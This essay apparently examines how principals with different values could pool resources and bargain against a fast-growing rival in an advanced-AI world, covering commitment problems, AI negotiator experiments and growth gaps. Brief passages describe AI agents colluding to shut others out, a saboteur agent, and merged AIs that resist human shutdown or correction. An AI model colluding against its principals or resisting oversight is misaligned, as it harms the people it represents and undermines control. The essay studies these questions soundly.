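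The second principal would refuse only if each unit of resources the third principal spent harmed it more than spending a unit itself would help it. Some conflicts are that severe. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that some groups want others to have fewer resources. But if staying out means that the unified rival ends up with those resources, such a principal should compare the third principal's plans with the rival's.

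Allowing votes to block certain uses of the pooled resources helps principals who fear their partners' plans, but it worries those whose own plans are unpopular. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that majorities might ban the things a minority values most. It compares this with the criminalisation of psychedelic drugs, which some hedonists might consider among the best goods money can buy.

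Suppose the other two members could ban the third principal's preferred use of its 30, and its next best use is worth 12 to it. It could get 20 by working alone, so it will stay out if it thinks a ban is more than about 56% likely. Requiring a larger majority for a ban would reassure it, but would also allow more uses that other members find intolerable. The members could settle some of this in advance by agreeing on a short list of forbidden uses.

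Threats are harder to deal with. Christiano lists "value-sensitive bargaining", in which the outcome depends on what the parties value as well as what they own, among the ways strategy-stealing could fail. Suppose the third principal could destroy a forest worth 12 to the first, losing 1 itself, and demands 8 to leave it alone. If the first believes the threat, it does better to hand over 8 than to lose 12, and it may have no equivalent threat to make in return. Christiano also agreed with Dai that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

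Putting off the division lets members avoid explaining what they want, so they reveal less that others could use to threaten them. But pooling also makes every member richer, including any who would use their share for extortion. Members could agree that anyone who makes such a threat forfeits their share, but someone would have to enforce that rule.

Without enforcement, members may fight over the fund. Esteban and Sákovics (2003), in *Olson VS. Coase*, modelled three-way conflicts in which two parties can fight the third together but must then fight each other over the winnings. They found that no two parties would gain from such an alliance, either when the parties differed in strength or when they were equally strong but some had more similar preferences than others.

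The joint fund has the same weakness. If the three principals fought over the 90 at the end and destroyed half of it, they would average 15 each, less than the 20 each could have had alone. They would do better to stay apart if they expected a fight to destroy more than a third of the fund.

### A member whose power is growing

A sharing rule can also fail when everyone knows everyone else's values and strength, and nobody wants to do harm for its own sake. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how such a failure can lead states into wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to demand more later. But once it is stronger, it will gain by demanding more, and no higher authority can make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can, mainly because it fears the peace it would have to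 accept later rather than because it expects to be attacked.

Suppose one member's AI systems are improving faster than those of the rest. If a struggle for the whole fund began now, that member would have a 30% chance of winning, and the struggle would destroy 20% of the fund's value. The other members can therefore expect 70% × 80% = 56% of the fund's current value if they start the struggle now.

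If the others wait a year, the rising member's chance of winning a struggle will be 60%. It could then refuse anything less than 60% × 80% = 48% of the fund, leaving the others with at most 52%. The others do better by starting the struggle now, which would give them an expected 56% and the rising member 24%. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the others 60% and the rising member 40%. The rising member would promise to accept 40%, but the others have no reason to believe it would keep that promise once it could demand 48%.

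If its chance were going to rise only to 50%, it could insist on at most 40% later. The others would get 60%, more than they could get by acting now, so the deal would hold.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is worth more than the parties could save by avoiding a fight. Patient parties fail to agree when *s*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *s* is the shift in the chance of winning and *d* is the fraction a fight destroys.

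| Share of the fund a fight would destroy | Shift in power that blocks a deal |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |

These limits assume that the declining side keeps everything saved by avoiding a later fight. In Fearon's model, the rising side sets the terms and keeps those savings, so a smaller shift in power can block a deal. Suppose the declining side would lose one year's worth of the total benefits by fighting, and each side values next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's. An increase in the rising side's chance of winning from 30% to 35% would then block the deal.

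A dangerous rival can make the coalition more stable. If a fight destroyed 20% of the fund and let the rival take a quarter of what remained, the members would lose 40% in total, and only a shift of more than 67 points would break the deal. This protection would disappear once the rival was no longer a threat, which is when the members would expect to divide the fund.

Fearon sees the same logic in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligent AI.

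Carrying out an agreement can shift power between the parties. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries went to war. Members who moved all their computers into one member's territory would have a similar worry about that member. Fearon notes that the danger arises only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in one side's strength. Members therefore have a reason to pool in small instalments, although this takes time and a single leading AI model can't be handed over in pieces.

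The lottery has a commitment problem too. Powell points out that two states fighting over something indivisible would both do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the destruction. The risk that the loser may fight anyway stops them. Suppose the two losers of a lottery for the fund of 90 still control two-thirds of its computers, which gives them a two-thirds chance of taking it back. If the fight destroys 20% of the fund, each loser can expect 24 by breaking the agreement and nothing by keeping it.

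Independent enforcement would make many of these deals possible. In the example, the rising member can get 48% of the fund by breaking its promise, instead of 40%. If an enforcer could make it forfeit more than that extra 8% of the fund, it would no longer gain by breaking the promise, and the others could safely wait. Powell compares this with binding arbitration, which saves both sides the expense of a trial only if the loser can't ignore the ruling. The enforcer would also have to remain able to collect the penalty after the member had grown. Courts can often collect from a company, but states would need something else, perhaps software that controls access to the pooled resources.

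A rising member can also make its promise believable by limiting its own advantage. Fearon mentions the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its neighbours make gains too. The member in the example could give the others copies of its best AI systems, so that its chance of winning rose only to 50%. It would have good reason to, because it could get up to 44% of the fund in a deal, compared with 24% in a fight.

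## Whether AI negotiators remove the frictions

Much of the delay in bargaining comes from ordinary work, such as finding partners, exchanging proposals and drafting terms. AI agents could do most of it quickly and cheaply. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the optimistic case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that understands what they want and bargains for them.

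In one example, a delivery truck's normal route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for diesel fumes in the street, and the truck's agent either pays it or picks another route. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can band together at once and name a joint price. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. Krier thinks governments have imposed blunt rules largely because people could not afford to negotiate better ones. States would still have to enforce contracts, decide who starts with which rights, and stop people from doing things that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen.

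In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded. They expect AI agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost, so people will attempt deals they would not have bothered with before. But they leave open whether people will be better off overall. For example, when AI makes it easy to apply for jobs, employers can receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. A coalition's organisers would have the same trouble choosing among a million AI-written proposals.

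### What speed can shorten

Faster agents should reduce procedural delay, which causes most of the loss when the rival is growing quickly. A one-year procedure might consist of six months of drafting and checking, then six months of deliberation and ratification. If agents finish the drafting and checking in a day, a pie that halves every 3.6 months still loses 69% of its value, compared with 90% over the full year.

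AI negotiators could make strategic delay longer. People usually want to finish a negotiation because their time is valuable, but as Shahidi and colleagues point out, an agent is limited by computing power instead. It can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and keep going for longer. This makes it easier to hold out. The principals still lose whatever the rival's growth takes from them, but they have one less reason to settle.

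Speed also doesn't solve the problem of matching many parties who want different things. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, the economist Alex Imas and a co-author gave each of several AI agents one good and made it want another. Very small groups could barter, but the success rate fell below 50% once groups reached 8 to 12 agents. Twelve agents form 66 possible pairs, and an agent often has to trade for a good it doesn't want before it can get the one it does. A central planner helped slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs did little. With money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted.

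So the agents needed a common unit and a marketplace more than extra time to talk. Shares in a joint fund could serve as that unit for a coalition, at least for things members can own separately.

### Secrets that agents keep

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every bargaining procedure, so it still applies when agents bargain faster. The difficulty returns in Krier's proposal for dealing with homeowners who demand absurd prices from a developer. The homeowners form a club, and each privately tells the club's software the lowest price they would accept. The software then makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone gets the same price.

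That is true only if an owner's report can't change the price. Suppose three owners would accept $20,000, $30,000 and $150,000, and the developer would pay up to $300,000 in total, so a sale would create a gain of $100,000. If the club fixes the price at $100,000 each, the third owner refuses and the sale fails. A common price of $150,000 would satisfy all three but cost the developer $450,000. If the club pays the third owner more than the others, every owner has a reason to claim a high minimum.

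Krier also suggests a tax on high claims, so that someone who claims a property is worth $10 million to block a development has to pay tax on that amount. A similar rule worked well in DeSantis and colleagues' land experiment. But an authority has to collect the tax, and an owner who refuses for sincere reasons pays as much as one who is bluffing.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested how AI agents handle private information in 9,840 negotiations with nine language models. A seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The agents had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment.

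In the main experiment, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before losses from delay. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a deal was worthwhile at either level of demand. But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. Each round of delay cut a deal's value to each side by 10% to 60%, depending on how patient the experimenters had made that side. After those losses, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible gains. The strongest models found better deals than the weakest but took longer (3.25 rounds versus 2.75).

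Each agent knew how patient the other was, and their patience settings explained 90% of the variation the experiment produced in how they divided the gains. A principal could therefore get better terms by telling its agent to act more patient than the principal is, provided the other side believes it. If both principals do this, neither gains an advantage and the talks take longer. Talks took 3.39 rounds when both agents were patient, compared with 2.63 to 3.09 when one was less patient.

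### Sharing information

Revealing hidden values can make AI negotiators do worse. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of revealing them on ten models. In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. With the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many offers fell below the asking prices.

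Exact information had mixed effects when two agents traded two kinds of resource. It lowered the gains of GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of resource, it helped nine of the ten models, because the agents had many more possible trades to search. A coalition with many issues to settle is more like the ten-resource case. But agreement can come with a very uneven split. When two Grok 4.7 agents haggled over one item with up to six messages, exact information raised the agreement rate from 80% to 100%, and sellers who made the opening offer took 98.7% of the gains.

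Erdogan and colleagues got nearly the best possible result by giving the exact values to a mediator, which looked for the trade with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. This suggests that principals should tell a shared mediator what they want and keep it from each other. However, the experimenters gave this mediator the true values, and the theorem would still apply to a mediator that had to rely on the principals' own reports.

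The theorem would no longer apply if parties could prove what a deal was worth to them. A buyer with a low maximum price would gladly prove it, because that would bring the price down. Sellers would then assume that a buyer who offered no proof had a higher maximum. The remaining buyers with the lowest maximums would then want to prove theirs too, and so on, until sellers could infer the maximum of any buyer who stayed silent.

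AI makes parts of this practical. Both sides could let a neutral program inspect their agents and report only whether a deal is possible. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that parties commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question. A job applicant could then learn about maternity leave without seeming to plan to take it.

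Inspecting an agent reveals only what its principal told it, and a principal who wants better terms can lie to its agent about the least it would accept. Claims about costs or strength are easier to check, because there are records of chips, power stations and bank balances. Few records show how much a principal cares about a forest, and a principal who expected an inspection could change its behaviour to mislead the inspectors. Principals who fear threats also have good reason to refuse inspection, since an extortionist could use a list of what they value most.

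### Vetoes and binding promises

Vetoes obstruct AI agents much as they obstruct people. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), models voted on proposed changes. When their interests conflicted, majority rule led to a change in 15 of 24 runs, and unanimity in only 2. But unanimity reduced what the paper calls harmful exclusion by 41.7 percentage points, so the models faced a tradeoff between deadlock and overriding someone.

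*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) shows why agreement in large groups remains difficult even when negotiation is instant. Each party can use its veto to secure a private benefit *s*, or hold back and receive *b* if everyone else holds back too. If a party thinks each of the others will independently hold back with probability *q*, then holding back is worthwhile only when *bq*ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ *s*, where *n* is the number of parties. If *b* is ten times *s*, a party facing one other needs only 10% confidence that the other will hold back. In a group of ten, it needs 77% confidence in each of the others, and in a group of a hundred, 98%.

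AI agents could provide some of that confidence by drafting and checking thousands of conditional pledges in minutes, but any member could still hold out.

Binding software can also make holdout worse. A principal could lock its agent into refusing anything less than 60% of the gain, and if the other side has done the same, they can never agree. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, such deadlocks end when one side has an excuse to back down, but a program that nobody can change would rule out those excuses.

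### Hold-up

Hold-up means exploiting a partner's sunk investment, and it differs from holdout. A power company that won't join a coalition until it gets a larger share is holding out. Hold-up occurs if the company has already rebuilt its plant to suit one member's data centre and that member then offers almost nothing for the electricity. A company that expects this won't rebuild its plant.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) studied the hold-up problem with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Giving the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 could protect the seller. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller can expect to recover its costs.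 But if the option is renegotiable, the buyer can let it lapse and offer a much lower price.

The table shows how often sellers made the investment. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz that had the same basic structure.

| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price, whether or not the seller adapts | 23.4% | 0% |
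| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |

A renegotiable option encouraged people to invest, perhaps because they treated the agreed price as a standard of fairness. The AI sellers correctly expected the buyer to ignore that price. When Yao and colleagues separately asked AI buyers what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000, none offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change any investment decision. Delegating to AI agents may therefore remove a protection that people give each other without any contract.

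The option without renegotiation worked every time, but real parties would find it hard to keep to, because once the option has lapsed, both sides would still gain from a sale. Software might make the promise not to renegotiate credible, but only if neither principal could override it, since an agent that obeys its principal will break the promise when told to. Between states, whoever controls the computers could still interfere.

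Repeated dealings may restore some trust. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents with separate tasks and private deadlines bargained repeatedly for time on one shared machine. Agents that could remember earlier tasks sometimes gave up an immediate advantage to keep an old promise, mostly when they ran on newer models. Some agents also teamed up to shut others out. The everyday business of a coalition of actors with different values would resemble this repeated bargaining, but permanently dividing most of the world's resources would be closer to Yao and colleagues' one-shot game.

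### Merging goals

Wei Dai proposed a more radical way for AIs to cooperate in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). If two AIs each had an explicit utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, they could combine their functions into one and act as a single agent. They would then have no promises to enforce, because the compromise would be the merged agent's own goal.

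AI negotiators that merge into one agent would still have to bargain over how much weight each side's goals get. Suppose the merged agent divides 100 units between wilderness and hospitals, and each side's score is the square root of what its cause receives. The agent maximizes the weighted sum of the two scores. If both scores count equally, each cause gets 50 units. If the wilderness side's score counts double, wilderness gets 80. So an AI that can exaggerate how much it cares has the same motive to do so as a human bargainer, unless the other side can inspect its goals.

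Dai also saw a conflict between merging AIs and keeping them under human control. An AI that lets a person shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to someone else. The worry about delay assumes obedient AI, so the members of a coalition could merge their agents only by giving up some of their separate control, while a single owner has no need to merge agents.

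*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, objects that AIs may never have explicit utility functions, so they would be no better able to merge than people are. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people looking at each other's brain scans. Dai replied that AIs could still negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values, and thought that AIs with simpler values would have an advantage. If so, merging would be more useful to actors who want growth than to those who want many things.

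People usually can't write down their goals as scores. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of selling a house, where the owner mainly wants a high price and a quick sale. But a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to rank them. Principals deciding what the future should contain are in the buyer's position. They could still build a joint AI, fix each principal's weight, and instruct it to find out later what each one wants, which is another way of pooling now and dividing later. They wouldn't have to state their goals at the start, but they would have to trust the AI to interpret everyone fairly, and they could test this beforehand only on smaller decisions.

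### From trading games to values

Most of these experiments differ greatly from bargaining over values. The agents usually knew exactly what each outcome was worth to them, and they traded goods or money rather than deciding whether to give up something sacred. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may face uncertain preferences and changing goals. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have studied language models extensively in two-player games but have hardly looked at how they form coalitions.

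*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer. Five agents represented parties such as a company, a ministry and local communities, and negotiated over five issues in a series of projects. An agreement needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this knowledge raised the agreement rate (by up to 23 percentage points) only when the experimenters told them how to use it. The agents couldn't tell from a single refusal whether another agent was sabotaging the talks or honestly held a demanding position, and a coalition would need to make that distinction.

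### Human approval

Principals with a great deal at stake will want to check an agreement before it binds them, and they have good reason to. In Sarker and colleagues' baseline games, agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini without its reasoning mode agreed 99.5% of the time, but in 67.8% of games an agent accepted less than its own minimum. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, and the strongest never did. A simple program can catch a contract that loses money, but it can't tell whether a clause betrays a religious commitment.

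Human review could easily become the slowest step. Liang and Xu note that a round between agents takes seconds, while review and approval determine how fast the negotiation moves. A pie that halves every 3.6 months loses about 0.001% of its value over three one-minute rounds. If the principals take two weeks to approve each offer, three rounds take six weeks and the pie loses 23%.

Principals could save time by reviewing only the final text, or by setting limits in advance and letting their agents sign any deal within them. But to set those limits, each principal has to decide early what it could never accept. States also have to ratify the agreements they sign. Governments took longer to bring the Montreal Protocol into force than to negotiate it, so agents that settled its terms in an afternoon would have saved less than half the total time.

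### Who gains more

Members with better agents may get better terms. When GPT-5.2 was the seller in Liang and Xu's experiment, a buyer using the same model got 37.9% of the gains, and one using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. The company that made the model mattered more. When both sides used the same model, buyers received 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Members who know this might argue over whose agents to use before they start negotiating. Krier suggests that governments could give everyone access to a basic agent, though that wouldn't settle which company should supply it.

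The rival can use AI negotiators too, but it has less bargaining to speed up. AI negotiators therefore reduce the worry about bargaining delay, provided that the coalition's members adopt them. The rival could respond by having its own agents make separate offers to thousands of members, which would have been too expensive before.

AI may also speed up the rival's growth. If agents cut the procedure from twelve months to six, but the pie now halves in six months instead of twelve, the coalition still loses half of it.

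## Whether delay is fatal when the rival's resources compound

If a rival's resources double every year and everyone else's do too, the rival's share of the world's total stays the same. Separate principals could then bargain for twenty years and still own the same fraction when they signed. How much they lose by waiting depends on the growth gap, which is how much faster the rival's resources grow than theirs.

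### From 1% to half

Suppose the rival starts with 1% of the world's resources, so the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is 1 to 99. With a constant gap in growth rates, this ratio doubles in a fixed time, called the relative doubling time. The rival holds half the world's resources when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6).

| Relative doubling time | Rival's share after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to reach half |
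|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 39% | 99.7% | Nearly all | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 4% | 24% | 91% | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 1.3% | 2% | 4% | 33 years |

If the coalition grows as fast as the rival from the day it forms, its share stays what it was that day. Two years of bargaining would then reduce that share by more than a third of the world's resources in the first row and by almost nothing in the last.

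The ratio of the rival's resources to everyone else's can take much longer to double than the rival's resources do. If the rival's resources double every 12 months and everyone else's every 15, the ratio doubles only every 60 months, because 1/12 − 1/15 = 1/60.

The same delay also does less harm early on. Two doublings relative to the coalition raise the rival's share from 1% to 4%, but two more after it reaches 50% raise it to 80%. The examples of strategic delay, in which the pie halved at a steady rate, therefore fit a rival that already owns most of the world. If the rival starts with 1% and the relative doubling time is 3.6 months, the coalition loses about 8% of its share during a one-year procedure, compared with 90% of the pie in those examples.

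This slow start removes much of the pressure to settle. In the war of attrition over a 60/40 split, each bloc concedes at a rate proportional to how fast the pie is shrinking at that moment, and a rival with 1% hardly shrinks it. With a relative doubling time of one year, half of such contests would last more than 4.3 years, compared with three months for a pie that halves every year from the start. The average loss is still 20%, because the blocs wait until the rival is large enough to shrink the pie quickly.

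Part of the growth gap may have causes other than bargaining. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that authoritarian countries might grow their industry faster than democracies because they save more or are more willing to ignore environmental rules. A rival that wants only growth has good reason to save heavily and ignore those rules.

Suppose large pooled projects earn 30% a year and separate ones earn 20%. The rival reinvests everything and grows by 30% a year. The other principals spend a fifth of their income, so they grow by 16% a year if they invest separately and 24% if they pool their resources. The rival's resources would double relative to theirs in about 6 years without an agreement to pool, and in about 15 years with one. To keep up, they would also have to spend less. If they pooled their resources and spent only 2% of their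 income, which might be plenty in a very rich world, the relative doubling time would be about 150 years.

### Growth that speeds up with size

A constant growth gap may be the wrong model. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who then produce more output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this loop could make growth faster and faster as an economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is

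dx/dt = a·x^(1+e),

where *x* is a bloc's resources, *a* is a constant and *e* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If *e* is zero, growth is exponential and all blocs grow at the same rate. If *e* is 0.5, a bloc four times as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Its growth eventually runs away, meaning that the equation gives it infinite resources after a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the equation can hold only until growth meets some physical limit.

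Suppose there are 90 equal principals and a rival ten times as large as each, so the rival has 10% of the total. All follow the equation with *e* = 0.5. The first column of the table gives the time elapsed as a percentage of the time until the rival's growth runs away.

| Time elapsed | Rival's resources | Resources of all 90 principals | Rival's share | Principals who must unite to be larger than the rival |
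|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90 | 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 18 | 106 | 14% | 16 |
| 50% | 40 | 127 | 24% | 29 |
| 75% | 160 | 155 | 51% | More than 90 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 176 | 85% | More than 90 |

In this model, a bloc's growth depends only on its size, so if the principals unite while they are together larger than the rival, they grow faster than it does from then on. Their deadline falls just under 75% of the way to the point where the rival's growth runs away. If the rival's resources take one year to double at first, that point comes after about 3.4 years, and the principals have about two and a half years to unite.

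If the bargaining actors unite at the halfway mark, with resources of 127 against the rival's 40, their resources grow towards infinity while the rival's are still only about 208, and the rival's share shrinks towards zero. Increasing returns therefore favour the larger side if it unites in time. Under exponential growth, a coalition that formed late could only keep the share it had left, but with increasing returns it can win back what it lost.

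The last column shows that delay makes holdout easier. At the start, any 11 of the 90 principals can outgrow the rival, so no single principal is indispensable. At the halfway mark, it takes 29. Shortly before the deadline, it takes almost all 90, so each principal has something close to a veto and the coalition has little time left to deal with a holdout.

Increasing returns also discourage free riding, because a principal that stays outside the coalition falls behind along with the rival. But they give members a reason to shut others out. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal resources, 51 of whom trade only with each other and outgrow the remaining 49. After that, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that its members could use AI to make binding promises.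 A value-diverse coalition has no shared ideology, so it would depend more on binding promises.

Trade may provide much of the advantage of size without a general agreement. If countries trade freely, the size that matters is that of the whole trading bloc. Forethought gives the example of the United States, which has about a quarter of world output and could not outgrow the rest of the world alone if the other countries traded with each other. Principals who agree only on prices could be in the same position as those other countries, and a small rival that cut itself off from them would grow more slowly.

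Copying also narrows the gap, because followers can buy, take apart or steal technologies that the leader had to discover. This is partly why China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. Forethought doubts that a leading country could stop such copying without a large, coordinated effort, since its own companies would compete to sell abroad. It also expects much manufacturing to stay where the factories already are. For example, American AI systems might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany.

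A unified rival would keep secrets more easily because it has no competing companies inside it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks will become rarer once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know anything worth stealing. If so, the growth gap could widen just as growth speeds up.

### How large the gap might be

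Past differences in growth rates between countries were small. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. At that rate, Britain's income per head relative to Mali's took nearly a century to double. A rival that started with 1% of the world's resources and gained at the same pace would need more than 600 years to reach half.

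AI capabilities change much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from the AI evaluation organisation METR. They find that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. If the ratio of a rival's resources to everyone else's doubled that fast, the rival's share of all resources would grow from 1% to about half in two years.

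METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI model can finish. A model that can finish a two-day task instead of a one-day task does not give its owner twice as many chips, power stations or factories. The measure also favours work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR tried some tasks that require judgement, its staff found no useful evaluations among the new ones that AI models designed.

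Above all, the 3.6-month figure measures how fast the frontier moves, not how far ahead its owner is. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, from China, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

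A constant lag implies that the leader and the follower grow at the same rate. If capabilities double every 3.6 months and the follower is always 93 days behind, the leader is always about 1.8 times as capable. Raschka lists lags of 64 to 175 days for major open-weight models at release, with no steady increase since 2024. This is fairly strong evidence against a widening gap in the models people can use. It is weaker evidence about what the leading companies have, since, as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

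A constant lag can still become dangerous if progress speeds up. If capabilities doubled every month, a follower three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's capabilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

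If just one developer had such a speed-up, a gap would open. If its capabilities doubled every 3.6 months and everyone else's doubled every 7.2 months, the ratio between them would double every 7.2 months. It is less clear whether the process would keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the feedback. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding itself up, "far from inevitable".

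Estimates for the wider economy are more speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. Forethought expects the stock of machines, buildings and other physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do the full range of human work, and perhaps every few weeks at the limits of technology. It acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that much faster economic growth would depend on overcoming physical limits on resources, and notes doubts that AI can bring about such rapid change.

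If a rival's capital doubled every year while everyone else kept growing at today's rate, the relative doubling time would be just over a year, or longer if the others automated too. A relative doubling time of four months would therefore require much faster physical growth than Forethought expects at first. Forethought makes a similar point about a hypothetical company with $1 trillion of physical capital, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company would overtake the world within nine months only if its capital doubled every month. If its capital doubled every year, it would need almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew.

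*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower in advanced AI thousands of times, under a wide range of assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly capital could move, the leader's income became a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. That is a growth gap of about 26 percentage points a year, which doubles the leader's relative income every three years. A rival with the same advantage would go from 1% of the world's resources to half in 20 years.

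These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions Sytsma chose to sample, so they are not probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a lead in technology tends to widen or fade by itself. Sytsma sampled this parameter uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, where positive values mean the lead widens, so it widened by itself in about five runs out of eight, before any other feedback was counted. About 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from those runs. The simulations also show that a lead can grow in other ways, for example if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. They leave out alliances, so they can't show how a coalition would change the result.

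Even a moderate growth gap could be serious if institutions keep their present pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and note that many political procedures run on fixed schedules. If the last hundred years of history had happened ten times as fast, they point out, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that speed, a coalition that took two years to ratify an agreement would see twenty years' worth of change before it finished, and the terms might be out of date.

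### Whether a lost share is lost for good

Falling behind is fatal only if the coalition can't recover, and the rival's growth may slow before that point. Growth on Earth eventually runs into limits on land, energy and materials. Forethought expects that a leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing and that others would catch up. To keep its lead, a rival would need to control more of the scarce resources themselves.

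A rival that needs more land and energy could try to buy them, but this would bid up their price and make the principals who own them richer. The owners could also refuse to sell. How much of the rival's growth they can capture depends on whether it has competitors. The German factory owners in Forethought's example would keep most of the gains if several AI companies competed to work with them, and much less if there were only one.

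#### Stopping the rival early

While the rival has 1% of the world's resources, the actors who hold the other 99% might stop it. A company that size still needs chips, electricity and permits, and a single government could tax it, break it up or take it over. Forethought thinks a government would have strong security reasons to do so if the company seemed likely to outgrow the world. The LessWrong commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start could easily outgrow everyone else, but only if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo.

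Stopping a rival takes much less agreement than deciding what the future should contain. People who disagree about religion, wilderness and art may all prefer not to lose everything to a bloc that wants only growth. But one large trading partner could defeat an embargo by free riding. If the rival has nuclear weapons, trying to stop it could also be more dangerous than letting it grow.

The best time to act is when the evidence is weakest. If the rival's relative resources double every five years, two years of growth take it from 1% to 1.3%, which could look like an ordinary good run in business. A rival that hides part of its resources would make the change even harder to notice.

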